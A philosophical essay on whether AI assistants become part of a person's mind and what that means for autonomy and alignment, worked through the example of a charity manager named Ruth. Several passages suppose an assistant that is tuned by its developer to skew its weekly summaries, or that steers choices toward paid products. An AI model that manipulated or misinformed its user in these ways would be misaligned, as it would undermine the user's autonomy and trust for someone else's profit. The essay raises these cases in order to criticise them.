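# Human autonomy and value alignment when AI is part of how a person thinks

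## Extended minds, autonomy and alignment: the ideas needed

People have long used paper, calendars, maps and other people to help them think. An AI assistant can take on more of this work than most of these aids, since one program can keep a person's notes, draft her letters, set out her options and recommend one. Some philosophers hold that a tool used this closely becomes part of the person's mind, while others hold that it remains an outside influence, however strong. The disagreement bears on personal autonomy, which is roughly governing one's own life, and on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals they should. Both ideas are easiest to apply when the boundary between person and machine is clear.

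Suppose Ruth runs a small housing charity and works with an AI assistant all day. At eight she has it put her tasks in order, and she follows that order. She dictates the gist of a dozen emails and sends the assistant's drafts with small changes. Before lunch she pastes in quotes from two builders, reads the assistant's comparison, finds the reasons sound and hires the builder it ranks higher. In the evening she talks through an old plan to take a part-time degree. The assistant's summary of her week makes the plan look unrealistic, and she drops it. Ruth has worked like this for two years and, if a friend asks, she says she likes it.

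Ruth would say that she decided against the degree herself, and nobody forced her. But she could not easily say what she would have chosen without the assistant, because she now makes few plans without it. It is just as hard to say whether the assistant is "aligned" with her. It did what she asked, and its advice may have served what she cares about. But two years of advice may also have changed what she cares about, in which case the advice fits her values partly because it helped shape them.

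### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

The best-known argument that a tool can be part of a mind begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so pressing it replaces some of the turning they would otherwise do in their heads. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking and see no good reason to treat the button differently. Pointing out that the button is outside the skull doesn't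 answer them, because the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull.

Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the parity principle. Suppose that during a task, a part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it went on in the head. According to the principle, that part of the world is then part of the thinking, wherever it is and whatever it is made of.

Clark and Chalmers then turn from cognitive processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without having them in mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address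 in his notebook, and goes there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that part of his belief was in the notebook.

A sceptic can answer that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that we would then have to mention the notebook when explaining nearly everything Otto does, and that this is as unnecessary as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. If beliefs explain such actions, the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs.

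Not every notebook would do. Clark and Chalmers point to three features of Otto's case that play a crucial role:

- Constant availability: the notebook is always with Otto, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
- Easy access: he gets at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he finds there without checking it.

Clark and Chalmers add that Otto had consciously accepted each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they leave open whether a belief requires this. The question matters more for Ruth than for Otto, since the ranking of the two builders was new to her when she read it. She also doesn't endorse everything automatically, since she read the reasons first. Clark and Chalmers allow for borderline cases like this, and they think that in some of them there may be no fact about whether the belief is present.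 In 1998 they expected the Internet to fail several of the tests for most users, but they thought another person could pass them, such as one partner in an unusually interdependent couple.

They end by suggesting that Otto himself is best regarded as a coupling of a biological organism with outside resources, and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If that holds for Ruth, a company that changes her assistant overnight may be doing something to her, not only to a product she uses.

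Defenders of extended cognition hold that a tool outside the body can be part of a person's thinking, and so part of their mind. Defenders of embedded cognition accept that thinking depends heavily on such tools but deny that the tools are part of the mind (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018, *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*).

### A notation for people and their tools

The same AI system can relate to its user in quite different ways. *AI Extenders*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, illustrates this with machine translation. If a translator feeds in a whole novel and collects the result, the system has done the task and the translator's way of thinking has not changed. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this externalisation, or outsourcing.

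Now suppose the translator uses the system interactively every day. She learns which passages to hand over, sees where the output makes no sense, and corrects it as she goes. If she knows a little of both languages, the result can be much better than what she or the system would produce alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A whom a tool E extends in this way. The brackets show that there is still one thinker, who uses E as one of her own resources. When her subscription lapses and she has to translate unaided, she is A[∅], the same person without the tool.

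They write A+E for a collective of two parties. A translator who splits a book with a system that works through its own chapters would be close to this. On their view, this case differs from the interactive translation system in how independently the tool operates. The interactive system has no task of its own, and the translator stays in control of the whole.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual element that is coupled to a person to enable or improve her thinking, and whose removal takes away all of the benefit or more. The loss can exceed the benefit when skills atrophy, as when a translator who has relied on an AI system for years translates worse without it than she did before she had it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI. Someone who has studied the system's output and learnt its better turns of phrase keeps them when the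 system is removed, so they count that as internalisation. They also exclude drugs, which act on the brain and put no part of the thinking outside it.

Different descriptions fit different parts of Ruth's day. When she writes an email with the assistant, she looks like A[E]. When she pastes in two quotes and gets back a ranking, she has outsourced a comparison. If she lets the assistant run the charity's bookings for a week while she is away, A+E seems the better description. "The pair" is a neutral name for a person and the AI she thinks with, because it leaves open whether they are one mind or two parties.

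### Three accounts of autonomy

A person is autonomous when she governs her life by values and decisions that she would, on reflection, endorse as her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but disagree about why. Everyone is subject to influences she did not choose, so a theory of autonomy has to distinguish influences that merely contribute to a person's decisions from those that prevent her from making those decisions herself. Three proposals are relevant to Ruth's case.

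Harry Frankfurt's account depends on the person's attitude to her own desires. In passages from 1971 that Pomona College reproduces, he describes an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him. When the addict takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own drove him to it. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", a being with conflicting desires and no preference about which one moves it. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. He offered this as a theory of free will, and writers on autonomy adopted it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin, who held a similar view, later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desires. His revised view requires, among other things, that she be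 able to ask whether she does.

On Frankfurt's account, Ruth is probably autonomous, because she endorses her decision to stay out of university and is content to make decisions this way. How she came to have these attitudes doesn't matter on this account. Someone who thinks everybody's attitudes come from somewhere may see that as a strength, but it is a weakness for anyone worried about where Ruth's came from. She would lack autonomy on this account if she resented relying on the assistant but could not stop, however good its advice, because she would then resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

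On John Christman's 1991 account, whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Second, her lack of resistance is not explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. In correspondence with Mele, Christman added that the person must also be minimally rational now, not only while the desire was forming.

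To judge whether Ruth is autonomous, Christman would need to know more than that she is content now. Suppose that the developer tuned the assistant to favour plans that keep customers at their desks, and that its weekly summaries made her evenings look fuller than they were, without Ruth noticing. If she would have resisted had she seen her wish to study fade in this way, she is not autonomous with respect to her present wish to stay as she is. She would be autonomous in that respect if the summaries were accurate and she would not have objected at any step. Ruth might be indistinguishable today in the two cases, so applying Christman's test would require knowing how the assistant worked and what it had shown her, which a user can rarely find out.

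Relational accounts of autonomy include the people and conditions around a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist philosophers developed these accounts to answer critics who thought the ideal of autonomy conflicted with valuing social relationships. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar are among the philosophers who hold that a person needs self-respect and self-trust to form a point of view of her own, and that other people can keep her from developing that self-respect and self-trust. Christman (2025), in *Notes* in the current edition of the same encyclopedia, refers to Joel Anderson's view that autonomy needs "scaffolding" beyond personal relations, including the built environment and technology.

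On this account, the assistant can harm Ruth's autonomy even if its summaries are honest and its corrections fair. She might lose so much trust in her own judgement that she can no longer send a letter she wrote herself without having the assistant check it. But the assistant could equally have helped her. If she used to give way to an overbearing chairman, rehearsing her arguments with it in private might have given her the confidence to hold out. A relational theorist would want to know which of these had happened, and Ruth's endorsement could not settle that, since people with little self-trust often endorse their own deference.

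Frankfurt would count Ruth as autonomous as she is now, Christman would ask how she came to be that way, and Mackenzie and Stoljar would ask how the arrangement has affected her confidence in her own judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes local autonomy, which concerns a single action, from global autonomy, which concerns the person as a whole. Ruth may have chosen the builder autonomously while losing control of her larger plans.

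### Agency, and the "autonomy" of machines

Agency is the capacity to form intentions and act on them, and a person can have it without being autonomous. The unwilling addict is an agent when he plans to get the drug, pays for it and takes it, but he isn't autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person to a political leader who holds office but has no real power over what happens there. Ruth is an agent on all three accounts. She may well get more done than she did two years ago, but that is weak evidence about her autonomy.

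Engineers use "autonomy" in another sense. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions. The first six are a system's capacities to represent its surroundings, pursue goals, assign expected values to possible behaviours, select among them, plan and monitor itself, and learn from feedback. The seventh is autonomy, which means exercising the other six more or less without outside control or intervention. Even a sponge larva swimming towards the light, or a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, has a little agency in this sense.

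An engineer calls a driverless taxi autonomous because nobody steers it, even though the passenger sets the destination and the taxi need not have any view about whether its goals are its own. Ruth could be free of outside control at every moment of her day and still fail all three philosophers' tests. The two senses of autonomy can also conflict within a pair, since an assistant that acts for longer without supervision leaves the person fewer occasions to decide anything. For Hernández-Orallo and Vold, an assistant with more independence also looks less like an extender and more like a collaborator.

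### What there is to align

Alignment means making a system's aims fit the goals or values it ought to serve. This definition doesn't specify which system, which goals, or what makes those goals the right ones. Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe that people usually portray humans and AI systems as separate systems whose values and goals have to be brought into line. Treating them as separate makes all three fairly easy to specify, as long as the person's goals don't change while engineers work on the AI.

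Ruth's goals change, so the choice among theories of autonomy makes a practical difference. If the right goals are just the ones she endorses today, a developer could make the assistant fit her goals by changing her instead of the assistant. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a further condition, perhaps about how her goals arose or about her standing to question them. There are also five main answers to the question of which system to look at.

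- On the view that the AI is part of Ruth's mind, the thing to align is A[E], an extended person whose biological and artificial parts should all serve her values.
- Those who see the AI as an outside influence would align the AI itself, and the conduct of the company that supplies it, with the interests of the person who leans on it.
- A team, A+E, needs its two members to agree on their shared task and to fit their roles and expectations to each other.
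- If the AI is an assistant, its objective should be to serve the person's own goals, about which it starts out uncertain and has to learn.
- Others would align the pair as a whole, because person and AI change each other and can drift together towards ends that the person would not endorse on reflection.

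## AI as part of the person's mind

People who think an AI can be part of someone's mind separate person and machine the least. On their view, when Ruth works out a letter with her AI assistant, the thinking behind the letter is hers, just as a sum is hers when she does it on paper. Hernández-Orallo and Vold developed this view for AI. They distinguish extending a person's mind from other uses of AI, so the view doesn't cover every use.

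They place extension between outsourcing, where the system does the whole task, and internalisation, where the person learns the system's method and no longer needs it. They grant that internalisation seems more empowering, but expect it to become harder because AI systems may come to use concepts that people cannot understand, however good the explanation. Using an extender requires less understanding. Someone with a calculator has to learn the buttons, but not how it works.

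An AI extender also differs from a notebook because it does some cognitive work itself and adapts to its user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine one that detects a word its user tends to say just before a compelling argument, and suggests that word to prompt more such arguments. The user meanwhile learns what the tool does well and where it fails, and comes to judge her own abilities by what she can do with it.

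Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that a tool's lack of autonomy, in roughly the engineers' sense, is crucial to the difference between extending a person and collaborating with her. A tool can be very capable without this autonomy. A translation engine, for example, is very capable but has no task until somebody uses it.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that if a tool is part of a person's mind, nobody should interfere with that extended mind without permission, or take the tool away because its user can no longer pay. They also hold that what A[E] creates should belong to A alone. They reconsider the worry, discussed by the philosopher of technology John Danaher, that people deceive others when AI tools handle their social messages. If the sender is A[E], the message comes from the sender herself.

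Their paper concludes that designers should take full account of the extended person's capabilities and autonomy, jointly with an objective function for what the person and tool will be able to do together. An objective function is a formal statement of what a system should maximise. Designers need to consider both because a tool could raise what the two achieve while leaving the person little to decide. If Ruth's assistant aimed only to maximise the number of grant applications she sends, it might do best by writing them all and asking her to press a button. Hernández-Orallo and Vold give no formula for weighing her autonomy against the output, but they warn that an extender might add abilities faster than its user can master them, until the user loses control of the arrangement. They name mental laziness and company profit as likely causes.

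### A tool need not resemble the brain

The parity principle supports treating a tool as part of the mind only when the tool does something we would call thinking if it happened in the head. This fits Otto's notebook, which makes up for a failing memory. Vold and Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, point out that the principle fits enhancement less well because it uses a healthy biological mind as its standard. To show that a device can extend a memory that already works, a defender has to imagine someone, perhaps a Martian, who does the superhuman remembering inside the head. The paper also reports opposing criticisms of Clark and Chalmers's three conditions. Some critics think a finer description of human memory would exclude every notebook, while others think the existing conditions would make a whole library part of any visitor's mind.

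John Sutton, Richard Menary and other philosophers therefore argued for extension without relying on parity. On the complementarity view, an outside resource can be part of someone's thinking because it contributes something different from what her brain contributes, so long as the two together govern what she thinks and does. For example, brains are bad at holding fifty lines of symbols fixed while rearranging terms, so a mathematician writes her equations on a page, and her proof depends on both the page and her brain. Vold and Hernández-Orallo expect AI extenders to need an argument of this kind, since AI is useful largely because it handles more information than people can, faster and in new ways.

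The argument makes integration the test rather than resemblance, and philosophers disagree about what integration requires. Miłkowski and colleagues distinguish theorists who focus on a technology's causal role from those who focus on how a person handles it with her body. Vold and Hernández-Orallo follow Richard Heersmink, who lists eight dimensions of integration, including trust, durability, the flow of information between person and tool, and how closely the tool suits a particular user. Each dimension is a matter of degree and depends on the person as much as on the tool. An assistant could therefore be part of Ruth's mind but not part of her deputy's, since her deputy opens it only once a month.

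In some ways an AI extender is more like another person than like a notebook. Clark and Chalmers allowed that Otto might rely on Inga's memory instead of his own notes, and psychologists have studied couples who divide the work of remembering between them. Vold and Hernández-Orallo see two advantages in relying on AI instead. It avoids the worry that someone who always leans on another person's thinking and gives nothing back is using that person. They also think a device can be more stable than a friend, because its user can own it and carry it everywhere. That is doubtful for Ruth, who rents a service that its developer can alter or withdraw. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, noticed a similar weakness in smartphones. Otto's notebook contains the information he needs, but a phone mostly gives access to information stored elsewhere, so it is of little use for this purpose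 without a connection.

Andy Clark has since applied his view to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that building hybrid thinking systems, with non-biological parts, is basic to human nature, and that recognising this should change how we think about AI's threats and promises. If he is right, unaided thought is not the natural human state, and a critic has to explain what is wrong with this particular hybrid. His point about human nature doesn't settle where the mind ends, though, because a defender of embedded cognition can agree that people have always relied on tools.

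The idea can also apply to the AI system itself. Some language models look up outside documents before they answer, much as Otto looks things up in his notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, see a structural convergence between this design and the extended mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition also covers AI systems that rely on outside extenders, including humans.

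### Alignment without a second party

If the assistant is part of Ruth, there is no second party whose goals must be aligned with hers. Asking whether it shares her values would be like asking whether her memory does. One can still ask whether it works well as part of her, including whether it gives her true information, leaves her able to reason about her plans, and serves ends she would endorse on reflection.

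When Ruth's assistant works badly, the nearest comparison is a disorder of her own thinking. Vold and Hernández-Orallo come close to saying this. They note that medicine has tended to treat mental disorders as brain disorders, on the assumption that the mind ends at the brain. If it doesn't, explaining and treating some disorders may require looking beyond the brain. They imagine Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, whose augmented-reality glasses label objects, recognise her relatives' faces and warn her of hazards. If the glasses started giving the wrong names, Helen would no longer recognise her grandson, and a doctor who examined only her brain would miss the cause. Ruth's case could be similar. If her assistant's weekly summaries overstate how busy she is, she has a distorted picture of her life, as she might during a spell of low mood, even if nobody has betrayed her.

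The comparison affects how one would deal with the fault. An employer can watch a disloyal servant and dismiss him, but a disorder calls for diagnosis and for treatment with the patient's consent, and removing the affected part may do more harm than leaving it in. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore ask for extenders that people can give up without being disabled by the loss. They also want certification to cover how users fare when an extender changes or stops working, as well as while it runs.

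But even if the assistant is part of Ruth's mind, not everything it contributes is her own in the sense that matters for autonomy. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict is part of his mind, yet he regards it as a force other than his own. An assistant could be part of Ruth in the same unwelcome way. The extension view therefore makes alignment a problem within the person but doesn't solve it. The comparison with illness also leaves out the company. Hernández-Orallo and Vold foresee extenders that monitor people and look for whatever interventions will improve some metric, and they fear that such tools could degenerate into surveillance and manipulation. Someone other than Ruth chooses the metric and may profit from it, which is not true of most illnesses.

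### Trusting the tool without checking it

Automatic endorsement, one of Clark and Chalmers's three conditions, is hard to reconcile with good use of a language model. These models can give wrong answers that sound confident, so a careful user checks their output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a well-used language model fails the classical conditions and is something its user consults rather than an extension of her mind. A user who never checked would meet the endorsement condition, but Margondai and colleagues regard such unchecked acceptance as the main way in which people and AI fail together. Better use of an AI therefore seems to weaken the case for counting it as part of the user's mind.

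According to Smart, Clark once doubted that having Google on a phone could extend anyone's mind, because people evaluate what they find there. Smart replies that we shouldn't assume, without evidence, that people are so careful online. He also thinks that critics have read too strictly the condition that people accept the information automatically. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian points out that various processes assess even a biological memory before the person accepts it. Clark agrees that automatic checks of this sort, which run below awareness, apply to Otto's notebook too. He denies only that Otto has to scrutinize the notebook deliberately.

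This reply works for some users and some errors. An experienced translator may feel that a sentence is wrong before she can say why, and that unease is the kind of check Clark has in mind. Ruth has no such feel for builders' quotes. Her assistant's comparison would read just as smoothly without the cost of the scaffolding, and she would find the omission only by going back to the quotes.

A defender of the theory can also accept that blind trust makes a tool part of the mind, but deny that this makes the tool good to have. Brains produce false memories that people accept without question, and those memories are still part of the mind. An assistant that Ruth trusted blindly would likewise be a faulty part of her, as the comparison with a disorder suggests. This answer keeps the theory consistent but gives no reason to want such an extension.

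Margondai and colleagues prefer to drop the condition of automatic endorsement. They adopt Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, which requires close coupling and a benefit that disappears with the tool. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* explains that Clark and Chalmers wanted their conditions to stop the mind from spreading too far, and dropping one weakens that protection. Clark's example of what to keep out is an encyclopaedia that someone has paid for and stored in the garage. Without a condition on trust, the account depends heavily on how "coupled" is defined, since Ruth would also lose a benefit if her accountant retired. And if coupling comes in degrees, as Vold and Hernández-Orallo think, so presumably does being part of a mind. An AI could then belong only partly to Ruth's mind, and to the extent that it remained separate, it would still matter whether its aims fit hers.

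### Assistants that work alone

AI systems have become much more independent since Hernández-Orallo and Vold wrote in 2019. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The tasks come mainly from software and research engineering. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

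The 16-hour figure is the time a skilled person would need for the task, and a system may finish in far less. A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most work. Margondai and colleagues cite a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that tasks have to be about a quarter as long for the same systems to succeed on 80 per cent of them. Still, a user can now hand over a job that would take a skilled person two working days, with a fair chance that the system will complete it.

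An assistant used in this way fails Hernández-Orallo and Vold's test for an extender. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant on Friday to find a builder, and by Monday it has gathered quotes, questioned the firms and provisionally booked a date. She took no part in the thinking, so she has either outsourced the job or worked with a collaborator. The test applies to uses of a system rather than to products, so the same assistant could be an extender later on Monday morning, when Ruth works through a difficult letter with it line by line. Better agents still allow this second kind of use, but they give her a new choice between thinking something through with the AI and handing it over.

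Hernández-Orallo and Vold also say that a parent can extend a child's mind, even though parents are as autonomous as anyone. This is consistent with the condition if the condition is about the helper's role in the task. A parent who supplies a word when a child gets stuck isn't pursuing a project of her own at that moment. Likewise, an AI capable of running a business could serve as an extender while it helped Ruth finish a paragraph.

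A bolder defender could argue by parity that an assistant's unattended work might count as the person's own. People sometimes go to bed with a problem and wake up with the answer, and we still say they solved it, although they weren't attending to it. One difference is that sleeping on a problem produces an idea, which Ruth can accept or reject, while an agent may have written to three builders before she knows anything about it. This difference would be a weaker reason to exclude an assistant that only brought back ideas.

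Another possible defence is that AI systems aren't agents. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that a large language model is an autonomous agent, but they mean autonomy in a demanding philosophical sense, which involves having purposes of one's own. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's condition concerns autonomy in the engineers' sense, and a system with no purposes of its own can still do two days' work without Ruth.

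The difference between extender and agent also matters legally. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that where the law bars autonomous systems from a job, a firm may pair a person with the same system and present the two as an extended human, who then carries the responsibility. They call such people extended "zombies". The arrangement is formally A[E], but if the person merely passes on the output, the system has replaced her in practice.

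### Keeping the tool under review

Clark and Chalmers don't specify who applies their conditions, or how often. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, argues that this gap matters more for AI than for notebooks. Otto's notebook will be much the same next year, but an AI system can change after someone has come to rely on it, and it can change that person too. Oliveira points to research suggesting that recommendation systems can shift people's musical preferences even though nobody designed them to.

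Oliveira therefore adds a fourth condition, maintainability. A person must keep judging whether a tool is still available, accessible and trustworthy for as long as she relies on it, and she must drop it if it fails. To make this possible, developers should subordinate the AI to its user before they release it and give it an off switch. Oliveira also sees a danger in the parity principle, under which we ignore whether a contribution comes from inside or outside the head. Someone who ignores this in her own case may not know which part of the system is acting, and so be unable to stop it. Oliveira advises us to put off coupling our minds with AI until we understand it better.

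Maintainability seems to conflict with automatic endorsement, because nobody can both accept a tool's output without scrutiny and scrutinise it constantly. The two are compatible if the person reviews the tool from time to time rather than checking each output, as a driver relies on her brakes every day and has them tested once a year. Oliveira sometimes asks for more, describing the human mind as deciding, each time it has to act, whether to keep the system in place. It is hard to see how anyone could think fluently with a tool while repeatedly making that decision.

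A reviewer of the paper asked what would happen if the AI, rather than the human, did the maintenance, and Oliveira answers that the AI must depend on the human by design. That would let Ruth switch her assistant off, but it wouldn't protect her judgement about when to do so if two years of advice had shaped the standards she judges by. Giving the biological part authority over the rest also brings back the division between person and machine. Oliveira describes AI as an "agent-like entity" and expects its goals to conflict with ours. On this version of the view, the AI is a second party that belongs to the mind only as long as it passes inspection.

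### When the tool supplies part of the intention

In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) use the term "midtended cognition" for cases in which a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of a person's intentional making of something, while she keeps some sense of being its author. The term comes from Barandiaran and Almendros and suggests something between an intention and an extension. The paper begins with an example in which a person makes the same kind of contribution. You are telling colleagues that the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is too something, but you can't find the word. One of them offers "abstruse", and you adopt it as your own to finish expressing an opinion you already held.

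Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that existing theories miss this because they assume only the person has purposes. The early examples of extended minds mostly involved memory, where a good tool stays as it is. Later theorists gave materials a more active part, as when a potter discovers the shape of a pot by working the clay, but the clay still had no plan. A generative model trained on the history of pottery and on this potter's earlier work would be like clay that shapes itself in anticipation of her hands. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the model, like a road sign, has a purpose only because people gave it one, so they don't regard it as a second potter. Its new ability is to produce further things with purposes, as if one system could lay out the signs for a whole city.

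They sort cases along two dimensions. Width is how much context the system responds to, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the person's contributions and the system's are interleaved. When the two exchange whole texts or paragraphs, as in much current chatbot use, they are having a conversation. Midtended cognition begins below that level, with single words or notes, and continues down to movements too small to notice. Ruth converses with her assistant when it gives her a finished draft, and midtends when it completes her sentences as she types. Depth is a poor guide to importance, though. The conversation that ended her plan to take a degree mattered more than any sentence the assistant has completed.

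Midtended cognition also makes it harder to say what an AI should be aligned with. On a standard theory of action, associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, a belief and a desire exist before an intentional act and cause it, so one could compare what a system did with what the person already wanted. But if the system helps to form the intention, there may be no finished intention to use for the comparison. The person's sense of authorship can't replace it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, or what they would have said after more reading, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. Pérez-Verdugo had earlier described a smart racket that adjusts its player's movements. The player may feel that she is simply playing well, while the racket predicts her movements and alters the stroke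 in ways she is not fully aware of. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also see a more hopeful possibility, in which a writer treats each suggestion as a sign of what is predictable and deliberately writes something less predictable.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo worry mainly about commercial influence. They imagine a diner who is having fish on a hot day and hesitates over the wine. Her glasses have a built-in AI that has data on her tastes and the menu, and a voice in her ear suggests a white wine. She might have chosen it anyway, but she might also have chosen either of two others whose makers had not paid for the suggestion. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo fear an "intention economy", in which companies sell access to the process by which people make up their minds. A developer could tune a model to both a user's whole history and an investor's brands, and the user would have no way of knowing.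 The diner may enjoy the wine, so checking whether it suited her tastes would not reveal that someone had paid to influence her choice.

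## AI as an outside influence on the person

Many philosophers can agree that Ruth thinks differently with her assistant and that her work would suffer without it, and still regard the assistant as an outside influence on her mind.

### Coupling and constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that an object is part of a thinker's mind because the two interact closely. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Close interaction doesn't generally make one thing part of another. The nerve cells that run to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Likewise, even if Ruth consults her assistant all day and believes what it tells her, it could still be a tool that her mind uses rather than part of her mind.

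Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on in it. They propose two marks of a cognitive process. First, it involves content that doesn't come from convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but a thought can be about dogs without anyone's agreement. The entries in Otto's notebook have only conventional meaning. Second, it involves a particular kind of causal process, which psychologists describe with laws such as those of memory. People who try to recall a long list, for example, tend to do best with the first and last items, while a notebook preserves every entry equally well. Adams and Aizawa grant that a mind could in principle extend beyond the head, but claim that, on the evidence, no human mind does.

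Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the joke misses his point. A single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think that there is a spiral in front of the monkey, yet it is part of the system that sees the spiral. Likewise, a pencil or a notebook doesn't have to think to be part of a larger system that does. Clark asks when an object belongs to such a system, and he and Chalmers proposed availability, access and trust as the conditions. He adds that Adams and Aizawa need coupling too, because even if an object is the right kind of thing to be part of a mind, only its connections can determine whose mind it is part of.

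This reply answers the pencil example, but it does not settle whether Clark's conditions are the right ones. Clark focuses on what the notebook does for Otto, while Adams and Aizawa focus on the process by which it does so. Adams and Aizawa admit that cognitive psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so neither side can appeal to an agreed definition.

Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is also out of date. In their 2010 chapter, they pointed out that the brain can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while DVD players, phones, personal computers and other devices could not. They explained the difference by saying that brains and devices process information on different principles. AI systems now do all three things. They may still work on different principles from the brain, but a difference in ability is no longer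 evidence that they do. The test of content is also harder to apply to AI. The words in a notebook get their meaning from the people who write and read them, but it is less clear where the internal states of a trained network get theirs.

### Rupert's simpler explanation

Robert Rupert, who published his first challenge to extended cognition in 2004, relies less on a definition of the cognitive. The embedded account explains Otto's walk to the museum using only his belief that the address is in the notebook and what he then reads there. The extended account adds that he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. Rupert argues that if this addition explains nothing further, we should leave it out, because it would require us to revise our idea of a mind for no gain.

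Clark and Chalmers also appealed to simplicity in defending Otto's belief, because their account uses the same kind of explanation for Otto as for Inga. The opposing account can claim to be simpler in a different way, because it counts fewer things as parts of minds.

*The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) summarises a further argument from Rupert's 2009 book. Psychologists' models separate a lasting set of components, which have fairly stable relations to one another, from the changing outside factors that combine with them to produce intelligent behaviour. Ruth uses her memory and eyesight in every task, whereas a map helps with one and a colleague with another. Rupert identifies the mind with the lasting set and argues that everything in that set is in fact inside the body.

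Wheeler accepts that a mind may grow and shrink as a person picks up tools and puts them down. A defender of extension could also accept Rupert's standard but dispute the result. Ruth has used her assistant for two years in nearly everything she does, so it looks more like one of the lasting components than a map does. If so, Rupert's argument excludes most tools but might not always exclude hers. Miłkowski and colleagues think such either-or disputes are outdated, because researchers increasingly model the whole mechanism, including the tools. Such a model of how Ruth chooses a builder could be the same whether or not we call the assistant part of her mind.

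### Tools that drop out of sight

Wheeler defends the extended mind in other work, but he doubts that we should want every smart tool to become part of us. Philosophers call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it, as a skilled carpenter stops noticing the hammer and a blind person with a cane attends to the pavement at its tip. Many designers aim for transparency, and some defenders of extended cognition think a tool must be transparent to become part of a mind.

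People also call a device transparent when its users can understand how it works. Wheeler separates the two senses because a device can have either property without the other. A jammed typewriter with its cover off is hard to ignore but fairly easy to understand. People may use predictive text on a phone for hours without noticing it, though few could explain its suggestions.

Wheeler warns about AI that people don't notice while using it, even though it classifies things in ways they would not. He cites a 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, who altered photographs of cars so slightly that people could see no difference. A network that had learnt to recognise cars classified the altered photographs as something else. Engineers can train a network on such examples, but Wheeler suspects that similar errors will turn up elsewhere. Suppose a pair of glasses classifies people and situations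 for a wearer who no longer notices it doing so. A wrong classification could change how she treats a stranger before she has thought about him. If the glasses are also part of her mind, the classification is one of her own unconscious beliefs, and other people may hold her responsible for it.

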